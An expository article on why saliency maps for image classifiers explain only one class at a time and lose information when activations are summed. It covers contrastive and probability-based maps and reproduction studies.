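# Limits of saliency maps as explanation interfaces: one class at a time, and information lost in adding up

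## What a saliency map shows and what is said against it

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to mark the parts that most influenced a neural network's output. The brighter an area, the stronger its influence. People use these maps mostly with image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "Labrador retriever" or "soup bowl". Saliency maps for deep networks date back to 2013 and are still widely used. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count feature attribution, the technique behind the maps, among the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who rely on them.

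*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an article in the online journal *Distill*, argued that a saliency map shows the evidence for only one class at a time, and that adding up a network's internal signals by position loses much of the explanation. Most of this criticism is about what the map leaves out, so it would hold even if every number behind the map were right. Understanding it requires knowing what a classifier computes between the pixels and its answer, and where a map discards some of those numbers.

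### From pixels to probabilities

The network in the *Distill* article is GoogLeNet, which won the classification part of the 2014 ImageNet contest, where the task was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists its layers. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

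The hidden layers lie between input and output. Most of the computation here happens in convolutional layers, where a small window slides across the previous layer's grid of numbers. At every stop, the layer multiplies the numbers in the window by a fixed set of learned weights and adds up the products. GoogLeNet then replaces any negative result with zero. Each set of weights defines a channel, a learned detector applied at every position. Its output at one position is an activation, and a high activation means that the patch of image there contains something the detector responds to. Detectors in early layers tend to respond to edges, and those in later layers to shapes and parts of objects. Olah and colleagues found channels for dog snouts and several for floppy ears, which seem to respond to ears of different length and droopiness.

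The outputs of one hidden layer for one image form a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth, called the activation cube. In the layer that Szegedy and colleagues list as inception 4d and the *Distill* article calls mixed4d, the cube has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, for a total of 103,488 activations. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap. The cube holds 528 numbers at each position, one per detector. A channel is one detector's outputs across all positions, so it forms a 14-by-14 grid. For a floppy-ear detector, that grid is near zero except where the photograph has something like a floppy ear.

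After mixed4d come three more modules of the same type, an average over the positions that remain, and a last linear layer that puts out 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits, the network's raw scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With S_c for the logit of class c and P_c for its probability,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there were only three, with logits of 5 for Labrador retriever, 4 for golden retriever and 1 for tiger cat. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities come to 72%, 27% and 1%. If the golden retriever's logit now fell from 4 to 1, the Labrador's probability would rise to 96% with no change at all in its own logit. A logit is the score of one class, while a probability depends on every logit at once.

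### One number for every pixel

An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input, or one unit inside the network, contributed to a chosen output, called the target. One way to get attributions is to hide parts of the input one at a time and measure how the output changes. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* divides a photograph into nine regions and blacks them out in turn. Blacking out the top-centre region lowered the classifier's confidence from 95% to 67%, the largest drop of the nine, so that region gets the highest attribution. This method takes a lot of computation, because every region needs its own run of the network and a fine-grained map needs hundreds of runs.

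Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got a value for every pixel from a single backward pass. They began with an imaginary classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, S_c(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written out as one long list of numbers. There the size of each weight in w directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

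w = ∂S_c/∂I, taken at I₀

This w is the gradient. For each colour value in the image, it gives the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used in training, computes all of these rates together.

The method runs the image forward through the network and backpropagates from the logit of a chosen class, which yields three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour. It then drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue gets 0.05. Each pixel's colour in the map shows this number. Simonyan and colleagues did this for the highest-scoring class and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

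They used the logit as the target, as they had in a companion experiment that generated an artificial image typical of a class. They explained there that a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, and they wanted the result to concern the class in question.

The maps do carry information about where things are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where an entry has to draw a box around the object. Their network was trained only on image labels, never on boxes, and its error rate was 46.4%. The winner, which was not limited to image labels in training, got 29.9%. But their result was better than the 50.0% they got the year before with a fully supervised entry built on an older kind of model.

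A bright pixel in such a map is one where a slight change would move the logit a lot, which can be very different from a pixel that contributed a lot. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this problem as saturation. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x − y) outputs zero when both inputs are 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero and the map would mark neither input. Yet the two inputs together are the whole reason for the zero, since the output would be 1 if both were 0.

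### The same calculation inside the network

Nothing ties the gradient to pixels. One can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer and ask how the logit changes with each activation there. Olah and colleagues did this and multiplied the two numbers together:

attribution of a unit = a × ∂S_c/∂a

where a is the unit's activation. This is activation times gradient. A unit with an activation of 3, in a place where the Labrador logit rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, gets 0.6. A unit that did not fire gets zero however steep the gradient. Compared with Simonyan's map, the product takes account of how strongly the detector responded, and it keeps its sign, so a unit can count against a class.

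The product is still a linear estimate. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a follow-up in the same journal, the estimate is exact at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer because the logits depend linearly on the activations there. Three more modules separate mixed4d from the logits, so the estimate can be off at that layer. Olah and colleagues called the method fairly simple and said that essentially any other could replace it in their displays.

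For one class, mixed4d has 103,488 attributions, too many to look at individually. There are two obvious ways to add them up. Summing over the 528 channels at each position gives 196 numbers, called the spatial attribution, which can be coloured and stretched over the photograph as a saliency map. Summing over the 196 positions in each channel gives 528 numbers, called the channel attribution, which can be sorted into a list of detectors. Both sets of numbers add up to the same total.

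### Other ways to compute a map

Most saliency maps in use come from five families of methods. Gradient methods, of which Simonyan's is the simplest, use the derivative of the target at the actual image, or average the derivatives over noisy copies of it. Path-integral methods, most notably the integrated gradients of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradient along a series of images from a blank baseline to the real one, so that the attributions sum to the difference between the two scores. Class activation methods, such as the one Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Grad-CAM*, add up the channels of a late convolutional layer with weights specific to the class and enlarge the coarse result to the size of the image. Relevance propagation starts with the target's score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under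 a rule that keeps the total constant. Occlusion methods, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied to these classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

The main families of saliency methods are old for the field but still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) proposes a new attribution method based on game theory and compares it with gradient, relevance, class activation and perturbation methods.

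Saliency methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog next to a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. Molnar comments that nobody has a ground truth to settle such cases, and it is hard to see how one would get it for a network of this size.

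So the accuracy of the numbers is still in dispute, but the 2018 objections are mostly about how the results of all these methods are usually shown, as one number per location for one target.

### The objections of 2018

Olah and colleagues first doubted that the pixel should be the primary unit of attribution. They wrote that a pixel's meaning is "extremely entangled with other pixels", does not survive simple changes of brightness or contrast, and is far removed from a concept such as "Labrador retriever". Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, a university course chapter, makes a similar point about speckled gradient maps. It is implausible that a dark pixel between two bright ones had no importance, because all three probably belong to one shape that the network detected.

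Some experimental evidence supports the remark about brightness. Kindermans and colleagues, whose work Molnar's chapter summarises, added the same constant shift to every image and altered the first layer of a second network to cancel it. The two networks gave identical predictions and had identical gradients, but some attribution maps still changed. Since the gradients were the same, the fault must lie in what a method does with them afterwards, such as multiplying them by the pixel's own value.

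This objection does not apply to every saliency map. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes, class activation methods had already moved the saliency interface from input gradients to spatial feature maps in hidden layers. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that these methods resemble their own, but criticized them because the result goes straight back onto the image and the reader learns nothing about what the hidden layer had detected.

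"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also calls saliency maps a very limited type of interface. A map shows attribution for only one class at a time. GoogLeNet has 1,000 logits, so any photograph has 1,000 such maps, and the reader normally sees only the one for the winning class. The classes include both "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog", and a map for one doesn't show how the same patch of fur affected the other. The display also doesn't let the reader probe a point more deeply. A reader who finds a bright patch on a dog's head can't tell from the map whether an ear, an eye or the texture of the fur was responsible.

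That inability has a cause, which the article identifies a little later. A saliency map cuts the activation cube by position and adds up everything at each position, all 528 channels in the case of mixed4d, and after that nobody can tell which detectors there contributed most to the classification. (In a pixel map like Simonyan's the sum is less visible but it happens all the same: the chain rule adds up the effects of a pixel along every path through the network, whichever channels the path runs through.)

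How much this loss matters depends on whether the channels mean anything. A channel's share of the Labrador score is worth knowing if the channel detects floppy ears, but it explains little if the channel responds to an odd mixture of things. Olah and colleagues picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and even there they found some that respond to both cats and cars. They also had doubts about attribution itself, since an output may come from interactions between inputs that no list of separate contributions can represent, though they thought the danger was small between adjacent layers. They called their own interfaces speculative, and the article argues from worked examples, with no experiment on users. Arithmetic is enough to show that a sum discards information, but the claim that readers are worse off for it needs empirical evidence.

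The article criticises lists of channels as strongly as spatial maps. It says both ways of adding up are "extremely lossy and can miss important parts of the story". Its example is again the floppy ear. It is interesting that the ear detector helped to produce the answer "Labrador retriever", but much more interesting when we also know where the detector fired, which a channel total doesn't show.

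"The story" here means the account of how the network arrived at its answer. A spatial map could mark every patch of the photograph that raised the Labrador score and still omit that ear detectors raised it in one patch and fur detectors in another. Leaving blank a patch that affected the score is a separate fault, which is not alleged in the *Distill* passage. Simonyan and colleagues had come close to describing that fault five years earlier, when they warned that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and used the colours of the image to extend the marked area to the rest of it. Proof that summing over channels destroys information would not show that any important region goes unmarked.

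## Why a saliency map explains one class at a time

A saliency map covers one class for two separate reasons. The calculation behind it explains a single number, and the picture can show only one value at each pixel.

Backpropagation starts at the network's output with a list with one entry per class. To explain "Labrador retriever", the method enters a 1 for that class and a 0 for the other 999, and the backward pass returns the gradient of the Labrador logit with respect to the input. If beagle also gets a 1, the pass returns the gradient of the sum of the two logits. Each pass gives the gradient of a single number, whatever values are in the list.

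With 1,000 classes and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, there are 50,176,000 attributions, one per pixel and class. A saliency map shows the 50,176 for one class. Computing maps for the other 999 classes would take 999 more backward passes, which is slow but possible. For one interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues computed the attribution from every position of a hidden layer to all 1,000 classes, which comes to 196,000 numbers at layer mixed4d. When the reader points at a position, a legend lists the classes that position contributes to most.

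The limit comes from the display and its default, and a reader can always ask for a map of another class. How much a second map helps depends on what a logit measures.

### Evidence that several classes share

Suppose a network has to label a photograph of a dog and knows only three classes. Two regions of the photograph contribute to the logits, and each logit is the sum of its two contributions:

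| | Labrador | Beagle | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ears | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

The Labrador map gives the body a 5 and the ears a 1, so the body is bright and the ears are faint. But the body doesn't explain why the answer was Labrador rather than beagle, because it adds 5 to both logits. The gap of 2 between them comes entirely from the ears. The beagle map doesn't help much, since the body is the bright part there too. The reader would have to subtract one map from the other, which is hard to do by eye, especially when each heatmap is scaled to its own brightest point.

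The body does help distinguish Labrador from cat, accounting for 5 of the 6 points between their logits. Evidence shared by two classes doesn't help decide between them, but it can help distinguish either one from a third. Even in a comparison with both other classes, though, the ears matter more than the map suggests. If the ears contributed nothing, the logits would be 5, 5 and 0, and Labrador's probability would drop from 88% to 50%. If the body contributed nothing, the logits would be 1, −1 and 0, and the probability would drop only to 67%.

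### Logits can move while the probabilities stay put

Adding 10 to the body's contribution for every class raises the logits to 16, 14 and 10. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so all three probabilities stay the same. But the body's value in the Labrador map rises from 5 to 15, while the ears stay at 1. The cat map, which was blank before, now shows the dog's body at full brightness, even though the probability of cat is still 0.2%.

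Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general argument. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The altered network therefore has the same probabilities as the original for every image, and the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, it can be chosen to make a logit-based map look like almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

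Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit to keep other classes out of the result. But adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit's gradient may have nothing to do with choosing the class.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, that gives the same probabilities as the original. The altered network's logit-based heatmaps, computed at the last convolutional layer, tend to be the same whatever class the image belongs to. In one example, they mark the upper left corner of the picture, while the original network's heatmaps mark lines drawn on the grass. The alteration doesn't change heatmaps that use the probability as their target.

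The same thing happens in a linear model, where attribution is least controversial. A feature with value x_i and weight w_i for a class contributes w_i·x_i to that class's logit. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, add the same amount δ to the feature's weight for every class. Every logit moves by δ·x_i, so the prediction doesn't change, but the feature's attribution for every class also grows by δ·x_i. Subtracting the average weight of the other classes from each class's weight before computing the attribution cancels this change.

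Wang and Wang also compare two ways of building a two-class classifier. One has a single output, which a formula turns into the probability of one class. The other has two outputs and a softmax. They prove that training makes the weights of the single output equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in the two-output design. A saliency map of the single output is therefore already a comparison of the two classes. With two outputs, neither class's map is enough by itself to explain the answer.

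Maps from ordinary networks, which have no added corner-marking function, usually mark something recognisable. Srinivas and Fleuret treat this as a puzzle, because nothing in the probabilities requires it. They note that one can read a logit as an unscaled measure of how likely an image is, given the class, in which case its gradient shows how to make the picture more typical of the class. They hypothesise that the maps look sensible because this implied model of images happens to be close to the real distribution of photographs. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the implied model closer to the real distribution. This made the gradient maps more structured and more explanatory, but lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Training that weakened the match had the opposite effect on the maps.

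If they are right, a bright patch in an ordinary map shows what makes the picture look like a Labrador photograph, which can be quite different from what made the network prefer Labrador to beagle. We can't tell from this how large the shared part is in networks that people use, but switching the target class gives some idea.

### Switching the class

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made that switch with five methods from the Grad-CAM family: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, AblationCAM and LayerCAM. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images at random and kept the ones the network classified correctly. They made two maps of each image, one for the winning class and one for the runner-up, and measured what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common.

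The null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%. They applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of how far each image's overlap lies from 50% and on which side. A method passes if the test rejects the hypothesis at the usual 5% level. These are the results for four networks trained on ImageNet, with the remedy that Williamson and colleagues propose, also named CASE, in the last row:

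| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| AblationCAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| LayerCAM | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| ScoreCAM | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| CASE | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The five existing methods pass in 10 of 20 cases, a more mixed result than the abstract's claim that many widely used methods produce nearly identical explanations whatever the class. A method can fail with an overlap of 60%, which is far from identical. Still, the 50% limit is generous, since two random sets of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of their pixels. In nine of the ten failures the reported p-value is 1, so the typical overlap was clearly above half.

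The measure is also coarse because ResNet-50's last convolutional stage has only 7 by 7 positions. The brightest 5% of the enlarged map covers the area of about two and a half positions, so two maps that peak at the same position will overlap heavily even if they differ everywhere else.

Every method passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues made the maps at its last convolution, and this held when they retrained the network five times on CIFAR-100. On average, fewer than 20 channels are active for a class at that layer, compared with several hundred in the other networks. At the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where around 1,050 channels are typically active, every existing method except ScoreCAM failed. They infer that the sparse convolutional layer holds features specific to each class.

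A simpler explanation may be that a map made at this kind of convolution in DenseNet-201 leaves out most of what the classifier receives. The convolution outputs only 32 channels, and the network joins them to 1,888 others before it classifies. We can therefore infer little about the whole decision from the fact that the map changes with the class.

#### The projection remedy

CASE tries to remove what the target class shares with its rivals. It first looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on held-out images. It then takes the gradient of the target's logit at the last convolutional layer, γ, and the average of the three rivals' gradients, γ̄, and keeps

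γ⊥ = γ − (γ·γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

This is the part of γ at right angles to γ̄. As usual, the method then multiplies it by the activations, adds up the channels at each position, sets negative results to zero and enlarges the map.

In the dog example, suppose one channel detects the body and another the ears, both with an activation of 1, and beagle is the only rival. Then γ is (5, 1) and γ̄ is (5, −1). The projection leaves about (0.38, 1.92), so the ears are now five times as bright as the body.

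The method passes the overlap test on all four networks and at both DenseNet layers. Some of this success is by construction, because the runner-up will often be one of the confused classes whose direction the method removes. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee a sensible map. With beagle as the target and Labrador as the rival, the projection leaves (0.38, −1.92). The negative value goes to zero, so the beagle map marks only the body, even though the body doesn't favour beagle over Labrador at all. The beagle and Labrador maps share no bright region and would pass the test easily. The projection also doesn't fully fix the shift problem. Adding 10 to the body for every class changes the Labrador result to (0.13, 1.99), whereas simply subtracting the two gradients gives (0, 2) with or without the shift.

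If a class and its rivals had almost the same gradient, the projection would leave almost nothing. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for such cases and found none in which the remainder was shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This check is lenient, because a remainder of one percent would also pass, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would display it at full brightness. Varying the number of rivals from 1 to 10 made little difference.

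Williamson and colleagues also tested whether the marked regions matter to the prediction, by covering the brightest 5% of pixels and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On ConvNeXt the average drop was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for AblationCAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169). On DenseNet and ResNet no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147) produced significantly larger drops than CASE (0.132). They explain this as a trade-off. Covering evidence that all dogs share can greatly lower the Labrador's probability, because non-dog classes become more probable, but a map designed to show differences between breeds will tend to leave that evidence unmarked.

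The paper contradicts itself in two places. Its text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods with a larger drop than CASE on VGG, but in the table its drop is 0.102, significantly smaller than CASE's. The caption to three ResNet examples describes ScoreCAM's explanations as often visually identical or absent, although ScoreCAM is the only existing method that passes on that network. Absent maps may be part of the reason it passes, since a nearly blank map can overlap little with the map it is compared with. The table entries probably deserve more weight than the caption because they come from the whole sample. All the results are for convolutional networks and single-label photographs.

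### Propagation rules that lose the class

Relevance propagation, which distributes the target's score backwards layer by layer, has a more serious problem because it can produce nearly the same map for different classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied it to three ImageNet networks, including GoogLeNet. They made four maps for each image, one for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. All four maps were almost identical. On photographs with both a zebra and an elephant, the zebra map and the elephant map each marked both animals.

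Gu and colleagues attributed the defect to gates set during the forward pass. A unit that output zero gets no relevance, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends relevance back only to the unit that supplied that value. These gates depend on the image and are the same for every class. If this is right, plain gradient maps should have the same defect.

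Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, reject that explanation. Plain gradients pass through the same gates, and by their analysis they don't lose the class. They trace the problem to a rule that many of these methods use, under which a unit hands its relevance down only along positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w⁺_ij / Σ_k a_k·w⁺_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, a_i is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, and w⁺_ij is the weight between them with negative values set to zero. Each layer then acts as a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same result. The choice of class can then change only the overall size or sign of the relevance values, and scaling the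 map for display removes the difference in size.

The relevance lists for two classes can become nearly identical within a few layers. For example, in a network with two units per layer, each unit might send 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If one class starts with (1, 0) and a second with (0, 1), they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer, and (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) after two. After four layers, corresponding entries differ by less than 0.002. Mixing with positive shares always brings the lists closer together, but negative weights can keep them apart.

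Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 photographs by comparing the map for each image's true class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, a relative of VGG19, the positive-only rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, has the same defect, though for a somewhat different reason. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion don't have it.

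Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed. Without a ground truth to check against, people can easily blame the network for an odd map. The usual test images also show a single class of object, so a map that marks the object looks right whichever class it was computed for. Some practitioners now use the positive-only rule just for the convolutional layers and keep negative weights in the final layers. When Sixt and colleagues tested this combination on VGG-16, changing the class made whole areas of the map brighter or darker but didn't bring out different details within them.

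Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single explanation for these methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They say the rank-one argument covers relevance propagation but not guided backpropagation, while an older theory covers only guided backpropagation. They argue that the methods all filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map line up with the input image. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, they prove that the map approaches the image as the number of units grows. They use this to explain why the maps barely change when someone scrambles the network's weights. They don't directly address switching the class, but a map that mostly reproduces the image can hardly depend much on the class.

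### When similar maps may be right

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two maps for one photograph of an animal. One shows the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and the two maps are essentially the same. Rudin worries that people see only the husky map, find it convincing and gain false confidence in both the method and the network. One photograph can't show how often this happens, but the shifted dog example shows one way it can happen, since the cat map there marked the dog's body as brightly as the Labrador map did.

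Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, found some evidence that it does help people tell classes apart. They took photographs with objects of two classes, showed crowd workers a visualisation for one of them and asked which class it depicted. Workers chose correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, and 61% when it was multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. Guessing would give 50%, so the first result fits the finding that guided backpropagation nearly ignores the class, and Grad-CAM clearly adds something. But 61% is a modest score on a fairly easy task. Two different objects usually occupy different parts of a photograph, and the workers didn't have to distinguish between two breeds using visualisations of a single dog.

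Similar maps for two breeds may be correct, since the network may use the same region to identify both. The overlap test can't distinguish this case from a faulty method, because nobody knows how much the maps should differ. The second-ranked class is often closely related to the top one, and Williamson and colleagues don't report results separately for related and unrelated pairs.

Wang and Wang give an example of this with a photograph of a black-footed albatross that their network misclassified as a northern fulmar, assigning probabilities of 73% to the fulmar and 22% to the albatross. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes, which they accept as accurate because both scores depend on it. They then blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map. The albatross probability fell below 5%, though it should have risen or stayed the same if those pixels had been evidence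 against the albatross. It fell because most of the bird's features matter to both classes and matter more to the fulmar.

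## Maps that compare or combine several classes

Subtraction is the simplest way to remove evidence that two classes share. The result is a contrastive map, which shows what favours one class over one or more named alternatives. Wang and Wang cite several earlier writers who argue that people asking for an explanation usually have such alternatives in mind. For example, someone who asks why the network answered "northern fulmar" probably wants to know why it didn't answer "albatross".

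### Three ways to subtract

Let φ_t be the attribution of some feature for the target class t, and φ_s its attribution for a rival class s. With n classes in all, Wang and Wang define three contrasts:

max contrast = φ_t − φ_r, where r is the rival with the highest logit

mean contrast = φ_t − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{s≠t} φ_s

weighted contrast = φ_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φ_s, where α_s = exp(S_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(S_k)

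The paper takes max and mean contrast from earlier work and proposes weighted contrast itself. In weighted contrast, the weight α_s is the softmax probability of rival class s when the target class is left out.

In the body-and-ears example, beagle has a logit of 4 and cat a logit of 0, so for the target "Labrador" the weights are 0.982 for beagle and 0.018 for cat. The three contrasts then look like this:

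| | Body | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Single-class map | 5 | 1 |
| Mean contrast | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.09 | 1.98 |

Max and weighted contrast both make the ears bright and the body dark. Weighted contrast still gives the body a small value because the body helps rule out the cat. In each formula, the weights on the rival classes add to one, so an equal shift for every class cancels out.

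Mean contrast weights every rival class equally, which works badly when most of them are unrelated to the picture. Suppose beagle were the only other dog among ImageNet's 999 rivals, and neither region contributed anything to the remaining 998. Mean contrast would then give the body 4.995 and the ears 1.001, almost the same values as in the single-class map. Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast maps were almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps for a network that classifies 200 bird species.

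Max contrast compares each class only with its strongest rival. The two leading classes are each other's strongest rivals, so their maps are exact negatives and the second adds no information. Max contrast can also miss a strong third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third class, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more, but max contrast didn't.

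### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

Weighted contrast has a practical advantage, because nobody needs to compute a map for every class and then subtract. It is enough to backpropagate from the probability of the target class. The derivatives of softmax are

∂P_t/∂S_t = P_t(1 − P_t)  and  ∂P_t/∂S_s = −P_t·P_s for s ≠ t

so by the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to an activation a is

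∂P_t/∂a = P_t(1 − P_t) ∂S_t/∂a − Σ_{s≠t} P_t·P_s ∂S_s/∂a

Dividing P_s by 1 − P_t removes the target class from the softmax sum and gives exactly α_s. Taking P_t(1 − P_t) out of both terms therefore leaves

∂P_t/∂a = P_t(1 − P_t) [∂S_t/∂a − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∂S_s/∂a]

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front is the same for every activation, so it cancels when software scales the map for display. For the Labrador, the factor is about 0.106, which reduces 0.09 and 1.98 to 0.01 and 0.21.

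The factor becomes very small when the network is nearly certain of the class, and rounding errors can then spoil the map. Using the log-odds, log(P_t/(1 − P_t)), as the target avoids this, because its gradient is the bracket alone.

The equivalence is exact for plain gradients and for activation times gradient, where the same activation multiplies every term. Grad-CAM normally ends by setting negative values to zero, and subtracting two maps after that step gives a different result from subtracting them before it. Wang and Wang therefore leave the step out, which also keeps the evidence against the class visible.

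For integrated gradients, Wang and Wang rely on a special case. If a network replaces negative results with zero and has no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), and the baseline is a black image, then the integrated gradients of a logit equal the input times the gradient. Many networks do have bias terms. Even without them, integrated gradients computed on the probability instead would use different weights, because the α_s change along the path from the black image, where all classes are equally likely, to the photograph. Wang and Wang also extend the equivalence to relevance propagation through input times gradient, but this covers its basic rule and not the positive-only rule, which loses the class information.

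Wang and Wang also warn that researchers often mix up the two targets, the logit and the probability. Classification models in the software library PyTorch usually end at the logits, so people often apply integrated gradients to a logit even though the method's inventors proposed it for the probability. In Wang and Wang's experiments, logit-based maps located the object better, while probability-based maps better showed what separates the classes, so they don't recommend the probability for every purpose.

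### The blurring tests and their reproduction

Wang and Wang's albatross photograph shows how much the target can matter. Blurring the negative pixels of the ordinary Grad-CAM map lowered the probability of albatross. Blurring those of the weighted map raised it from 22% to 84% and lowered the fulmar's probability from 73% to 0.2%. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, note that the figure mislabels this bird. So the network may not have misclassified it, though this doesn't affect the probabilities.

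The main experiment used VGG-16 on five sets of photographs with closely related classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang took the images whose second class had a probability above 10%. For each of the two leading classes, they made a map, kept the pixels with positive values and blurred the rest. They then measured the relative probability of that class, meaning its share when only the top two count. If the map marks what favours the class, its share should rise. These are the averages for the second class with Grad-CAM, where the second row comes from the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues:

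| | Unblurred | Logit map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Birds, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

The reproduction's results were close to the original's, even though Eriksson and colleagues trained their own network and made both maps blur the same number of pixels. The table also shows that logit maps carry some information about the class. On four of the five datasets, keeping the pixels the maps mark for the second class put that class ahead on average, but on the bird dataset it stayed behind.

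A further experiment changed every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount, up or down depending on the sign of its attribution. Eriksson and colleagues could reproduce it only after correcting a printed equation and learning from Wang and Wang that the real limit on the change was 0.003, not the printed 0.001. Changes based on max and weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy, while those based on the logit gradient and mean contrast raised the logit.

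Eriksson and colleagues object that all these tests use the class probability to judge the maps. In their view, a map computed from the probability will obviously do better on such a test than one computed from the logit. For tiny changes, this follows from calculus. If every pixel may change only by a small fixed amount, following the sign of a quantity's gradient is the fastest way to raise that quantity, so each gradient does best on a test that measures its own quantity. Blurring is a large change, so calculus doesn't guarantee the same result. But the blurring test still uses the probability to measure success, so it can't show whether the probability is the right thing to explain.

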